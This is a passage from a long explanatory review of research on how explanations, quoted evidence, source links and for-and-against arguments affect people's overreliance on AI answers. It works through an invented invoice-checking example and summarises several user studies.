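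Highlighting reduced overreliance on the easy biographies, but the benefit disappeared as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones highlighting may have increased overreliance. Difficulty means something different here than it did with the mazes, which is why this looks like the reverse of the maze result. Anyone can solve a maze with enough effort, and a highlighted path reduces that effort. Rereading an ambiguous biography may never settle whether it describes a physician or a surgeon, and highlighting words the reader has already seen adds no new information. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explanations of a model's inner workings help only on decisions where users can easily tell the answer themselves.

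Together, the maze and biography experiments suggest that explanations suit hard tasks when the hard part is finding the answer, but not when it is choosing between several plausible answers. The experiments differed in both the task and the kind of explanation, so comparing them can't show which mattered more.

In other tasks, no one can check the answer when the decision is made. Whether a defendant will reoffend depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, so no explanation can show that a prediction is correct. At most, it can show that the AI used false information or an absurd reason.

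Spelling and grammar corrections are easier to check, because people can compare them with rules they know. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, one with 210 people correcting short texts. It found that full explanations reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than partial ones did, and that both worked better than no explanation.

An explanation can also look easy to check when it isn't. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking LLM answers about food science, cites work by Li and others in which even specialists in knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) trusted wrong LLM answers too much when a helpful-looking visualisation came with them.

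### Where the effort goes

Checking usually takes several steps, some much more laborious than others, as *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out about scientific papers. The hypothetical clerk has to find the relevant clause, understand it, decide whether it applies and compare it with the invoice. If the answer quotes the clause, the clerk no longer has to search for it but still has to decide whether it applies. A designer has to organise the evidence only once, whereas everyone who checks an answer has to reconstruct whatever the screen leaves out.

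The slowest part of checking an answer can be getting usable evidence. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) watched ten scientists use an AI agent to analyse their own data on how cells are arranged in tissue. The agent gave them code, explanations and pictures, but not always the comparison that would reveal a mistake. One scientist wanted to check the cell boundaries the agent had drawn by viewing them over the original tissue image, but the agent produced fixed plots and counts of the cells it had flagged. The scientist got an interactive view only 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. Four of the ten used a separate image viewer to inspect data or results.

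When a good check takes a lot of work, people may settle for an easier one that misses important errors. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 researchers' descriptions of how they had used AI for a programming task. Over half said they had run the code, but only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. Running code reveals mistakes that make it crash, but not mistakes that produce a believable wrong number. The researchers' confidence in their ability to evaluate the output was not reliably associated with the checks they reported. Each researcher described a single task from memory, so some may have done checks they didn't mention.

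### What the clerk gains from a quoted clause

Two counts are enough to calculate how diagnostic an explanation is. Suppose the clerk compares each of the 100 invoices with the clause the AI quotes, and flags the verdict if it doesn't seem to match them. The clerk flags 10 of the 15 wrong verdicts and 7 of the 85 right ones. The clerk flags some right verdicts because the AI quoted an irrelevant clause, and misses some wrong ones because a different clause applies.

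The likelihood ratio is the share of wrong answers that show a sign divided by the share of right answers that show it:

(10 ÷ 15) ÷ (7 ÷ 85) ≈ 8

A mismatch is therefore about eight times as common among wrong verdicts as among right ones. Before the check, the odds that a verdict is wrong are 15 to 85. Multiplying them by this likelihood ratio gives 10 to 7, so the chance of error after a mismatch is 10 in 17, or 59%. Without a mismatch, the chance is 5 in 83, or 6%.

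A rationale that sounds equally convincing for right and wrong verdicts has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Suppose it made the clerk suspicious of 2 of the 15 wrong verdicts and 11 of the 85 right ones. Then 2 of the 13 suspected verdicts would be wrong, which is about 15%, the same chance of error as before the clerk read the rationale.

Of the 17 flagged verdicts, 10 (59%) are wrong and 7 are right, so a mismatch isn't enough reason to reject a verdict outright. Suppose the clerk instead reads the whole contract for each flagged invoice, and this always reveals the correct verdict. The next table compares this with the alternatives, on the assumption that the page-long rationale would lead the clerk to flag the same invoices.

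| Invented example | Minutes for 100 invoices | Errors caught | Minutes per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every verdict | almost 0 | 0 of 15 | — |
| Check the quoted clause, then read flagged contracts | 200 + 204 = 404 | 10 of 15 | 40 |
| Read the rationale, then read flagged contracts | 700 + 204 = 904 | 10 of 15 | 90 |
| Read every contract | 1,200 | 15 of 15 | 80 |

Checking the clause is worthwhile if a missed error loses the company more than about 40 minutes of work. Checking the rationale is worthwhile only if an error loses it about 90 minutes, but reading every contract already becomes worthwhile at 80. The company would therefore never have a reason to use the rationale, because it would do better to accept every verdict if errors do little harm and to read every contract if they do a lot. The rationale in the example is just as diagnostic as the clause, but it takes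 too long to check.

Reading every contract takes 796 minutes longer than checking clauses and catches five more errors, so it is the better choice when each missed error would waste more than about 160 minutes.

The calculation also changes with the AI's accuracy. If the AI were right 95% of the time and the clerk noticed mismatches at the same rates, the chance of error after a mismatch would fall to about 30%, and catching each error would take about 100 minutes. A check may therefore stop being worthwhile when the AI becomes more accurate.

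All this assumes that the clerk does the two-minute check every time. But Yazan and colleagues point out that users still decide whether to check an answer, even when the tools for checking are readily available. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulated users who influence one another's habits. Checking could collapse when these users saw others accept answers unchecked, but interfaces that kept checking easy and visible prevented this. Making checking easier did not by itself reduce the harm from overreliance in the simulation. The simulation is a very simplified model of checking, but its results are a reason to let the clerk's colleagues see which invoices somebody has checked. Designers can also slow users down with verification prompts, which require a question, a delay or an extra step before they accept an answer.

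### Deciding which errors to explain

Before building anything, a designer can list the mistakes the AI is likely to make, starting with those it has made before. For each one, the designer works out what the user would see if the AI had made that mistake and what they would see if it hadn't. If the two would look the same, a better-written explanation won't help the user catch the mistake, and the case needs another check.

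For the invented invoices, the list might look like this:

| Likely mistake | What the clerk would see | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The AI misapplies a cap on travel costs | The quoted cap contradicts the invoice | Show the clause beside the charge |
| The AI misreads a digit on a scanned invoice | Nothing, if the screen shows only the AI's transcription | Show the scanned line beside the transcription |
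| The AI quotes a clause that a later amendment replaced | Nothing, because the old clause fits the verdict | Send contracts with amendments for a full reading |
| The supplier has already billed for the same work | Nothing, because the charge complies with the contract | Have software search earlier invoices |
| The supplier never did the work | Nothing in either document | Ask the manager who ordered it |

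Only the first two mistakes require adding something to the clerk's screen. For the scanned invoice, the designer can add the original image so that the clerk can see the mistake. In the last three rows, a quoted clause might even do harm, because it would match the charge and make the verdict look sound.

The list will omit mistakes that nobody has thought of, so the clerk should also read the contracts for a few randomly chosen invoices without a mismatch. Reading 10 of those 83 would take two hours and find, on average, about six errors in every ten batches. Each error could become a new row in the table.

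## Showing sources and evidence instead of a verdict

Evidence-only assistance shows the user sources or quotations and leaves out the AI's verdict, argument and confidence. For example, an AI that has compared an invoice with a contract would give the clerk only the material it found.

| Invented example | Before: verdict with reasons | After: evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| What the clerk reads | "Complies. The contract sets maximum hourly rates for qualified staff, and the supplier's charges are consistent with them. The hours are reasonable for the work described, so the invoice can be paid." | Invoice, line 3: "Electrician, 14 hours at $140." Contract, clause 7.2, page 31: "The hourly rate for electricians shall not exceed $120." |
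| What the clerk can press | Accept / Reject | Complies / Does not comply / Open page 31 |

The paragraph on the first screen includes neither figure, so the clerk can't tell from it that the verdict is wrong. The second screen makes the mistake visible, but it also withholds the correct verdict on the 85 of 100 invoices that the hypothetical AI gets right, and the clerk may get some of those wrong alone. Showing evidence without a verdict is worthwhile only if the benefit when the AI is wrong outweighs the harm when it is right.

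### Dividing the work between people and an AI

The most detailed test of this choice is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which people judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters had already judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

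The researchers also trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model to check the sentences with a search engine. It split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web for each claim, selected quotations, explained whether they supported the claims and rated the sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The team ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common rating. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this rating. If 33 runs remained and 20 rated a sentence accurate, its confidence was 61%.

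The AI rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly. In the first experiment, 475 crowd workers with no AI help were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when the researchers took the majority vote on each sentence. However, on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were 71.3% accurate and the AI was 60.5% accurate. So the researchers used the people's majority vote for those sentences and the AI's rating for the rest, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

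These figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, but only about 111 were in the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125 or so were in sentences on which the AI was confident, so no improvement to the raters' screen could have caught them. The 89.3% may also be slightly too high. The researchers picked the 62% threshold because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, and they acknowledge that they didn't set it on separate data.

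### Nine forms of assistance

The next experiment tested whether the AI could help people with the 280 sentences even though it was less accurate on them than people were. Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without the AI, and the other nine each saw different parts of its output. Everyone could search the web, and those nine groups read a warning that the AI's output might be misleading.

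The table shows how often raters were right. "No clear change" means that the difference from unassisted raters was within chance.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's rating right | AI's rating wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7%, no clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3%, better | 79.3%, better | 64.0%, no clear change |
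| Rating | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Rating and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and ratings | 69.8%, no clear change | 86%, better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, ratings and confidence | No clear change | 84%, better | Worse |
| Two other combinations, without ratings | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite ratings | 64.9%, no clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

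Only the selected quotations, shown with the search results they came from, raised accuracy on the 280 sentences. Adding the AI's reasoning and ratings helped raters even more when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, however, judging from the figures, this addition cut their accuracy to about 45%, compared with 61.5% for people working alone.

Discrimination (d′), a single measure of how well raters told the AI's right ratings from its wrong ones, shows the same pattern. We can calculate it from how often raters agreed with each kind of rating, including ratings they never saw. It was about 0.85 without help, 0.95 with quotations, reasoning and ratings, and 1.18 with only quotations and search results. The reasoning and ratings mainly made raters more likely to agree with the AI, whereas the quotations improved their discrimination.

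Quotations could help even when the AI's rating was wrong, because the AI may have found the right web pages but drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Raters who saw only the raw search results took longer per sentence than any other group and were no more accurate than people without help, so the AI apparently helped by picking out a few relevant sentences. Still, every form of assistance made raters slower than working alone.

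The advantage of quotations is less secure than the table suggests. Its p-value is 0.023, but this was one of nine comparisons with the unassisted group, and a strict correction for that many would require a value below about 0.006. Quotations were clearly better than two of the other eight forms (the rating with confidence, and the two opposing outputs) but not clearly better than the remaining six. The team also repeated part of the experiment with a bonus, equal to the hourly rate, for people who got at least 80% of their ratings right. In that version, people who saw quotations scored 72.4% and those without help scored 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The bonus didn't reduce overreliance on the AI's reasoning and ratings, although paying more for correct answers had reduced overreliance in the maze experiments.

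### How practice removed the benefit

To measure the whole system's accuracy, Jain and colleagues recruited 264 people and had several of them rate each sentence with the help of quotations. People from the earlier experiments could take part again. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's confident ratings gave an accuracy of 91.3% on the whole set, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for the AI with unassisted people.

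This is complementary performance, which is rare when the AI is more accurate than the people. But the comparison between 91.3% and 89.3% isn't quite fair to the unassisted raters, because their votes came from the first experiment, when they had less practice. The researchers acknowledge that practice may explain part of the assisted group's high score.

A later round of experiments compared assisted and unassisted raters at the same time, drawing both from the same pool, which was now more experienced. Unassisted accuracy on individual ratings had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the whole set. On the 280 hard sentences it was 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the second experiment. The combined system was 90.3% accurate when these raters worked unassisted and 90.5% accurate when they saw quotations. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's ratings and confidence, were right about only 70.0% of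 the hard sentences, significantly less often than unassisted raters.

Sending uncertain cases to people therefore continued to help, while the benefit of showing them quotations almost disappeared. An evaluator who tested the hypothetical invoice screen on newly hired clerks might choose a design that no longer helped them a year later. Clerks who already know where to find the exceptions in contracts may also be harmed the most by a screen that shows them the AI's verdict.

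### Retrieved passages compared with explanations

An earlier experiment reached a similar result with much rougher evidence. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowd workers each judge 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check. One group of 16 saw only the claims. Three other groups saw ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, an explanation from ChatGPT that included its verdict, or both. A fifth group read ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly.

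| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | — |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

People who read paragraphs were about as accurate (73%) as people who read explanations (74%), and both groups were well above those who saw only the claim (59%). Explanations saved a minute and a half per claim, so they would be the better choice if errors did equal harm whatever their cause. But people who read explanations made a larger share of their errors by following ChatGPT when it was wrong. If every clerk at a company followed the same AI in this way, they would repeat the same mistakes on every similar invoice.

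The extra time is also due more to how this particular evidence was presented than to evidence in general. Ten paragraphs averaging 188 words make nearly 1,900 words to read for one claim, with the relevant part left unmarked. A single relevant quotation would take far less time to read.

Adding the paragraphs to the explanation took the most time and didn't clearly protect people from ChatGPT's errors. Si and colleagues say in their introduction that adding them significantly reduced overreliance, but the difference between 35% and 43% was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). With only 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

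Kim and colleagues also tested links to sources in the experiment where they found that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. This experiment was larger and used newer AI systems. Each person answered eight questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Participants saw responses from a fictitious assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Every response gave an answer, and some also included an explanation written by ChatGPT, three links found by the AI search engine Perplexity, or both.

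| What came with the answer | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 33% |
| Explanation | 83% | 22% |
| Links | 68% | 27% |
| Explanation and links | 77% | 20% |

Links alone, unlike explanations, reduced both kinds of error. People did best with links alone when Theta was wrong, and with links and an explanation when it was right.

Which of these two designs gives more correct answers depends on how often the AI is right. Theta was right 50% of the time, and people were correct 53% of the time with links alone and 52% with both. If people accepted answers at the same rates from an AI that was right 85% of the time, like the one in the invoice example, they would be correct 67% of the time with links alone and 71% with both. The two designs would give equal accuracy with an AI that was right about 57% of the time. Kim and colleagues also warn that showing only sources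 can lower overall accuracy when the AI knows much more than its users. A company that stood to lose ten times as much from a missed overcharge as from an unnecessary check might still prefer links alone.

The calculation applies only to people who, like these participants, know too little about the subject to beat an 85% accurate AI with either design. The hypothetical clerk can beat that AI, because comparing a rate with a cap takes ordinary skill once the right clause is on the screen.

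### Explanations that contradict themselves

An explanation sometimes contains evidence against its own conclusion. Kim and colleagues used twelve explanations for wrong answers, and three of them were self-contradictory. In one, the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half.

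People accepted the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. The contradictions arose by chance in ChatGPT's answers to three questions, so something else about those questions may account for part of the difference. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, contradictions were also the most common reason people gave for correctly rejecting a wrong explanation, at 41%.

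Contradictions in an explanation are a useful sign of error because they appear mostly when the answer is wrong. Training a model to write more consistent explanations without making its answers more accurate would remove one of the few signs of error that ordinary readers notice. Kim and colleagues instead suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions. Most readers need this help, since 70% acceptance means that the majority missed or ignored the contradiction.

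### Getting people to open the evidence

People have to read a source before it can help them check an answer against the facts. Kim and colleagues recorded clicks and found that people opened at least one link only 26% of the time when links were available. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the answer right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't open them and about 20% when there were no links. People who opened a link also spent about twice as long on the question. Careful people may be more likely both to open links and to answer correctly, so opening a link may not have caused the better answers.

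Some participants treated the links as a sign of quality without reading them. In their comments, 29 people said they had rejected answers without sources. This rule of thumb fails in a product that attaches links to every answer, right or wrong.

Putting the evidence on the same screen seems to make people much more willing to read it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowd workers eight claims to check. Each claim came with an AI's prediction and two short documents that opened in the same window. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants named the documents more often than anything else as a basis for their decisions.

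The two experiments differed in other ways. Participants in the newer one checked facts instead of answering trivia questions, and the explanations they read referred to the documents by number. The researchers also deliberately left out source names, so participants couldn't judge a document by its publisher without opening it. Any of these differences might have encouraged reading, but the gap is wide enough to justify putting the clause beside the invoice line instead of behind a link.

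People still checked the evidence less thoroughly when they were given an explanation. Warren and colleagues gave one group an explanation of the AI's prediction, another an explanation of its uncertainty, and a third no explanation. Participants without an explanation opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 57% and 55% in the other two groups. However, the explanations had no clear effect on overreliance. Participants used 39% of wrong predictions when an explanation supported the prediction, 32% when it described the AI's uncertainty, and 36% when there was no explanation. Overall, they used 73% of the correct predictions.

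Every group in the experiment had the documents, so the experiment can't show whether explanations built around evidence let people spot bad arguments more easily, as the researchers suggest they may. Participants who didn't use a prediction chose "Do more research", which carried no penalty, so the rates aren't comparable with those from experiments in which people had to commit to an answer.

In their pilot study, the researchers first asked people whether each claim was true. People often concentrated on reading the documents and paid little attention to the AI. Since the study was about how people use AI advice, the researchers changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction. A designer who wants the clerk to read the contract could ask "Does this invoice comply?" instead of "Do you accept this verdict?"

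### Evidence that doesn't change what people do

People can also become more cautious after reading detailed evidence, yet leave the AI's work unchanged. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that splits an AI's answer and the scientific papers behind it into separate claims, then matches the two sets. Readers can see which of the answer's claims the papers support, which have no support, and which relevant claims from the papers the answer left out.

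Twenty-six researchers each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration. One draft summarised four papers, and the other defended one of those papers against possible criticism. Each participant edited one draft with PaperTrail and the other with an ordinary interface that linked sentences to passages in the papers. They trusted the AI significantly less after using PaperTrail, but neither their confidence in their own edited text nor the amount of the AI's text they altered clearly changed.

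Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that participants kept relying on the AI's text to avoid a demanding task. Participants found the detail useful in principle, but it cluttered the screen and they had little time. The measure of reliance was crude, though, because it counted how many characters people changed and couldn't distinguish correcting a false claim from rewording a true one. If someone checked a sentence carefully and left it alone because it was sound, that would also have counted as reliance. The ordinary interface also showed passages from the papers, so the experiment compared two ways of presenting evidence and didn't test the effect of adding evidence to an answer that had none.

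Even a better measure may show less change in writing than in checking invoices, because mistakes in writing are harder to correct. PaperTrail made unsupported sentences easier to find but no easier to replace, and replacing one might mean reading a long paper on an unfamiliar subject. The clerk who sees a $140 charge beside a $120 cap only has to press a button. When correcting a mistake takes real work, a designer has to reduce that work too, for example by showing a passage the user could use to write a correct sentence.

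### Citations that don't support the answer

All the links in the experiment by Kim and colleagues led to real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate. Real products have often done worse. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Liu and others, which found that popular AI search engines frequently made statements their sources didn't support, and a case study by Alkaissi and McFarlane from the same year, in which ChatGPT invented medical references. Both predate today's systems by several generations, so they are better evidence of what kinds of failure occur than of how often they occur now. Kim and colleagues also warn that bad sources could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy, and most of their participants would never have opened the links to check.

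Software can rule out invented quotations. In Jain and colleagues' system, a program rejected any output whose quotations didn't match the search results word for word. The hypothetical company could do the same by searching the contract for the quoted clause and displaying it only if the exact words were there.

It is harder to check automatically whether a genuine quotation supports a claim. PaperTrail uses a language model to pick out the claims it compares. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested this step on biomedical abstracts, the model found 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked. If the model misses a claim in a paper, PaperTrail may mark a sound statement as unsupported, and people who trust the marks will change statements that were already correct.

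### Selective and missing evidence

A quotation can be accurate and still mislead, because whoever selects it decides where it stops. Warren and colleagues, for example, used the claim that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating the energy spent on building it. The real text it came from said this about badly placed windmills and added that one on a good site could repay the energy within three years. The researchers point out that evidence taken out of context could be very persuasive. Their participants seemed fairly alert to the problem, but the documents were short enough to read in full.

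The improved invoice screen has this weakness. Suppose clause 7.2 has a second sentence that allows $160 an hour for work after 6 p.m., and the electrician worked in the evening. The $140 charge and the AI's original verdict would then both be correct, but a clerk who saw only the first sentence would confidently reject the invoice. The screen should show the whole clause, with any exceptions and definitions it refers to, and let the clerk open the contract at the right page with one click.

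Evidence can also be missing. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten paragraphs contained every sentence needed to judge the claim in only 81.5% of cases. When something was missing, the accuracy of ChatGPT's explanations fell from 80% to 68%, and people's accuracy fell too. One participant, judging the false claim that the Bee Gees toured eleven times, reported finding a couple of tours in the paragraphs and nothing about eleven, but decided that the claim was true.

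People may find it hard to notice what isn't on the screen, and a quotation doesn't show what the AI failed to find. Listing the documents the AI searched would help the clerk a little. If the list reads "Contract and two amendments searched," someone who remembers a third amendment can see that the clause may be out of date.

### Readers who can't judge the source

Showing only evidence leaves the judgement to readers, who may not be equipped to make it. When Si and colleagues gave people both the paragraphs and a correct explanation, some still chose the wrong answer, most commonly (38%) because they had misinterpreted the evidence. These people would have done better if they had been given a verdict and followed it.

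Readers also need to know how far to trust a document. Warren and colleagues hid the sources' names so that participants' opinions of particular publishers wouldn't affect the results, and told participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. Participants objected that they couldn't fully trust documents from unknown sources. They looked for clues in the format, the language and, above all, the presence of statistics. Some found documents with figures more credible, although the screen didn't show where the figures came from.

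Designers can't give readers the expertise they lack, but they can show where each document came from, who wrote it and when. The clerk might compare the clause and the charge correctly and still be wrong if the AI had quoted a draft of the contract instead of the signed version. Unless the screen showed the document's date and status, the clerk couldn't tell which version the clause came from.

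## Arguments for and against, and contrasts with the user's own answer

Evidence often supports more than one answer. If a contract caps an electrician's rate at $120 but allows $160 for evening work, a clerk who sees both clauses still has to decide which one applies. A system could help by grouping the evidence by the answer it supports, without recommending one.

*Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes this approach and calls it evaluative AI. Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. Miller argues that most explainable AI works like Bluster. If the user finds its reasons unconvincing, it has little else to offer.

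The argument draws on research into how experts decide. According to Klein and others, people use intuition to narrow the options to a few, then consider those one by one. Good decision-makers look for evidence against each option as well as for it. Many bad decisions come from fixation, where people look for support for one hypothesis and neglect the others. Miller thinks recommendations encourage fixation, whereas people can't blindly follow a system that makes no recommendations.

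Suppose the clerk suspects that a charge of $140 an hour is too high and selects "Does not comply". An evaluative system would list the $120 cap as evidence for that answer and the evening rate as evidence against it. The clerk could then select "Complies" and see the evidence for and against that answer.

When Miller surveyed an audience of over 100 people, all but three preferred Prudence. The survey didn't test whether the friend they preferred would help them decide better. Miller also limits the proposal to fairly important decisions that come up rarely, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. Checking 100 routine invoices isn't that kind of work, although a dispute over one very large invoice might be.

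### How much a finding should count

A system that lists evidence for and against an answer has to work out which side each finding belongs on and how much it matters. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called weight of evidence. It is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the finding if it is false)

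A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative one counts against it, and a weight of zero does neither. Suppose the hypothesis is that an invoice overcharges, and the company's records give these figures:

| Invented example | Among invoices that overcharge | Among sound invoices | Ratio | Weight (log to base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is above the standard cap | 60% | 6% | 10 | +1.0 |
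| The project manager confirmed the hours | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| The invoice arrived on a Friday | 20% | 20% | 1 | 0 |

Weights are convenient because they can be added. Here they total +0.7, which means the three findings together are five times as likely if the invoice overcharges as they would be if it is sound.

Whether the invoice probably overcharges also depends on how common overcharging is. If one invoice in ten overcharges, the chance that this one does is only 36%, and a clerk who saw only the total weight might reject an invoice that was probably sound. Le and colleagues balanced their data so that every possible answer was equally common, but a company can't do that with the invoices it receives, so its screen would also have to show how common overcharging is.

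Adding weights also assumes that the findings are independent. If an urgent repair explains both a high rate and missing paperwork, adding the two weights would count the urgency twice.

A finding can also have a large weight for a reason an expert would dismiss. In Le and colleagues' example, dense hair in a photograph of a patient's skin might count heavily towards a diagnosis in the model, although it is medically irrelevant. They suggest multiplying each finding's weight by a factor for its importance, which the clinician would in effect set to zero for the hair.

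### Two experiments with different results

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. The AI's prediction was wrong for half the houses. One group saw the prediction and the weights of evidence for it. Another saw the same weights but not the prediction. A third saw the weights for all three prices but not the prediction, and this version is the closest to Miller's proposal.

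Participants divided 100 points among the three prices according to how likely they thought each was. The researchers graded these estimates with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated likelihood and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score most.

| What people saw | Overreliance | Underreliance | Brier score | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 0.29 | 0.28 |
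| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 54% | 41% | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53% | 24% | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The d′ values are calculated from the average rates in the table. In the second and third groups, "reliance" means that people agreed with a prediction they never saw.

Showing participants evidence on all three prices reduced overreliance by 21 percentage points and increased underreliance by 7. d′ also rose, so participants didn't only become warier. Those who saw this evidence took no longer than those who saw the prediction.

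Hiding the prediction wasn't enough to produce this result. The second group's overreliance fell by about as much, but its underreliance more than doubled. In a follow-up, 95 people did the same task and explained their choices. Those who saw evidence for a hidden prediction often ignored the evidence, apparently because they couldn't tell which price it supported.

As with links to sources, the better design depends on how accurate the AI is and how harmful each kind of error is. If people's rates of correct judgment when the AI is right and when it is wrong stayed the same, showing them the AI's prediction would lead to more correct judgments than hiding it once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time.

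For one house, all the weights favoured a medium price and some counted strongly against a high one, but the correct answer was high. Every participant in the follow-up who saw this evidence chose medium. This is a weakness in the method, because the weights come from the same model as the prediction. When the model is wrong about a house, its evidence about that house will also be misleading. A clause quoted from a contract is safer in this respect, because the AI selects the words but doesn't write them.

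*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit. In the experiment, 375 participants in Germany read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated how likely each was to earn more than the median income. Kornowicz offered up to £6 extra for accurate estimates to imitate the rare and fairly important decisions that Miller had in mind. The AI was a simple statistical model that correctly classified 15 of the 20 people in the study's pool.

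| What people saw | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| The AI's estimate | 0.173 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 |
| No help | 0.200 |
| The AI's estimate with evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence for and against, behind two buttons | 0.230 |

The last group represented evaluative AI, since people could choose which evidence to see and when. It had the worst average score, not far from the 0.25 that anyone would get by always answering 50%. The differences between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.154), so the experiment doesn't show that evaluative AI did harm.

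People's descriptions of their decisions are also discouraging for the proposal. People without help mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the person they were judging, while those with evaluative AI mentioned 1.6. Kornowicz suggests that people let the AI do some of the thinking for them. Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group opened the evidence in every round.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence from the start, while Kornowicz put it behind buttons. Le and colleagues' task also had three possible answers. When a question has only two possible answers, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so organising the evidence by answer adds little. Kornowicz's scores are also imprecise, because each person made only four estimates.

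In the favourable experiment, one display of the model's evidence worked better than two others. But the experiment had no group working without the AI, so it doesn't show whether that display made people more accurate than they would have been alone. Neither experiment tested the approach with the accountable experts Miller intended it for.

### Arguments about answers people can't check

LLMs can write the cases for and against an answer in ordinary prose. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared such two-sided explanations with the kinds that chatbots usually show. They used maths, physics and chemistry problems from JEE-Bench, a set of questions from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but probably not enough to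 solve the problems. The researchers wanted participants to depend on the explanations, since people who can solve a problem themselves may ignore them.

Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and judged whether each answer was correct. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants received $3 and another 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

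- The first group saw only the answer.
- The second also saw R1's full reasoning trace.
- The third saw a summary of the trace by another model, in fewer than 250 words.
- The fourth saw a one-sided rationale, in which another model argued that the answer was correct.
- The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, in which that model gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be wrong.

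| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgement accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% | 0.19 |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% | 0.32 |
| One-sided rationale | 75% | 58% | 58% | 0.46 |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 60% | 0.54 |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% | 0.58 |

The wrong-answer rates and d′ are calculated from the accuracy and right-answer rates that Palod and colleagues report. Using the slightly different acceptance rates in another of their tables would change d′ by up to 0.07.

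Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support "only". People who read full traces distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as those who read the two-sided explanation, and both groups judged the same number of answers correctly. The groups differed mainly in how readily they accepted answers.

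The paper also says that traces and one-sided rationales increased false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But in its results, false trust was 47% with the answer only and between 41% and 44% with each kind of explanation. Although one-sided rationales led people to accept more wrong answers, they increased acceptance of right answers even more.

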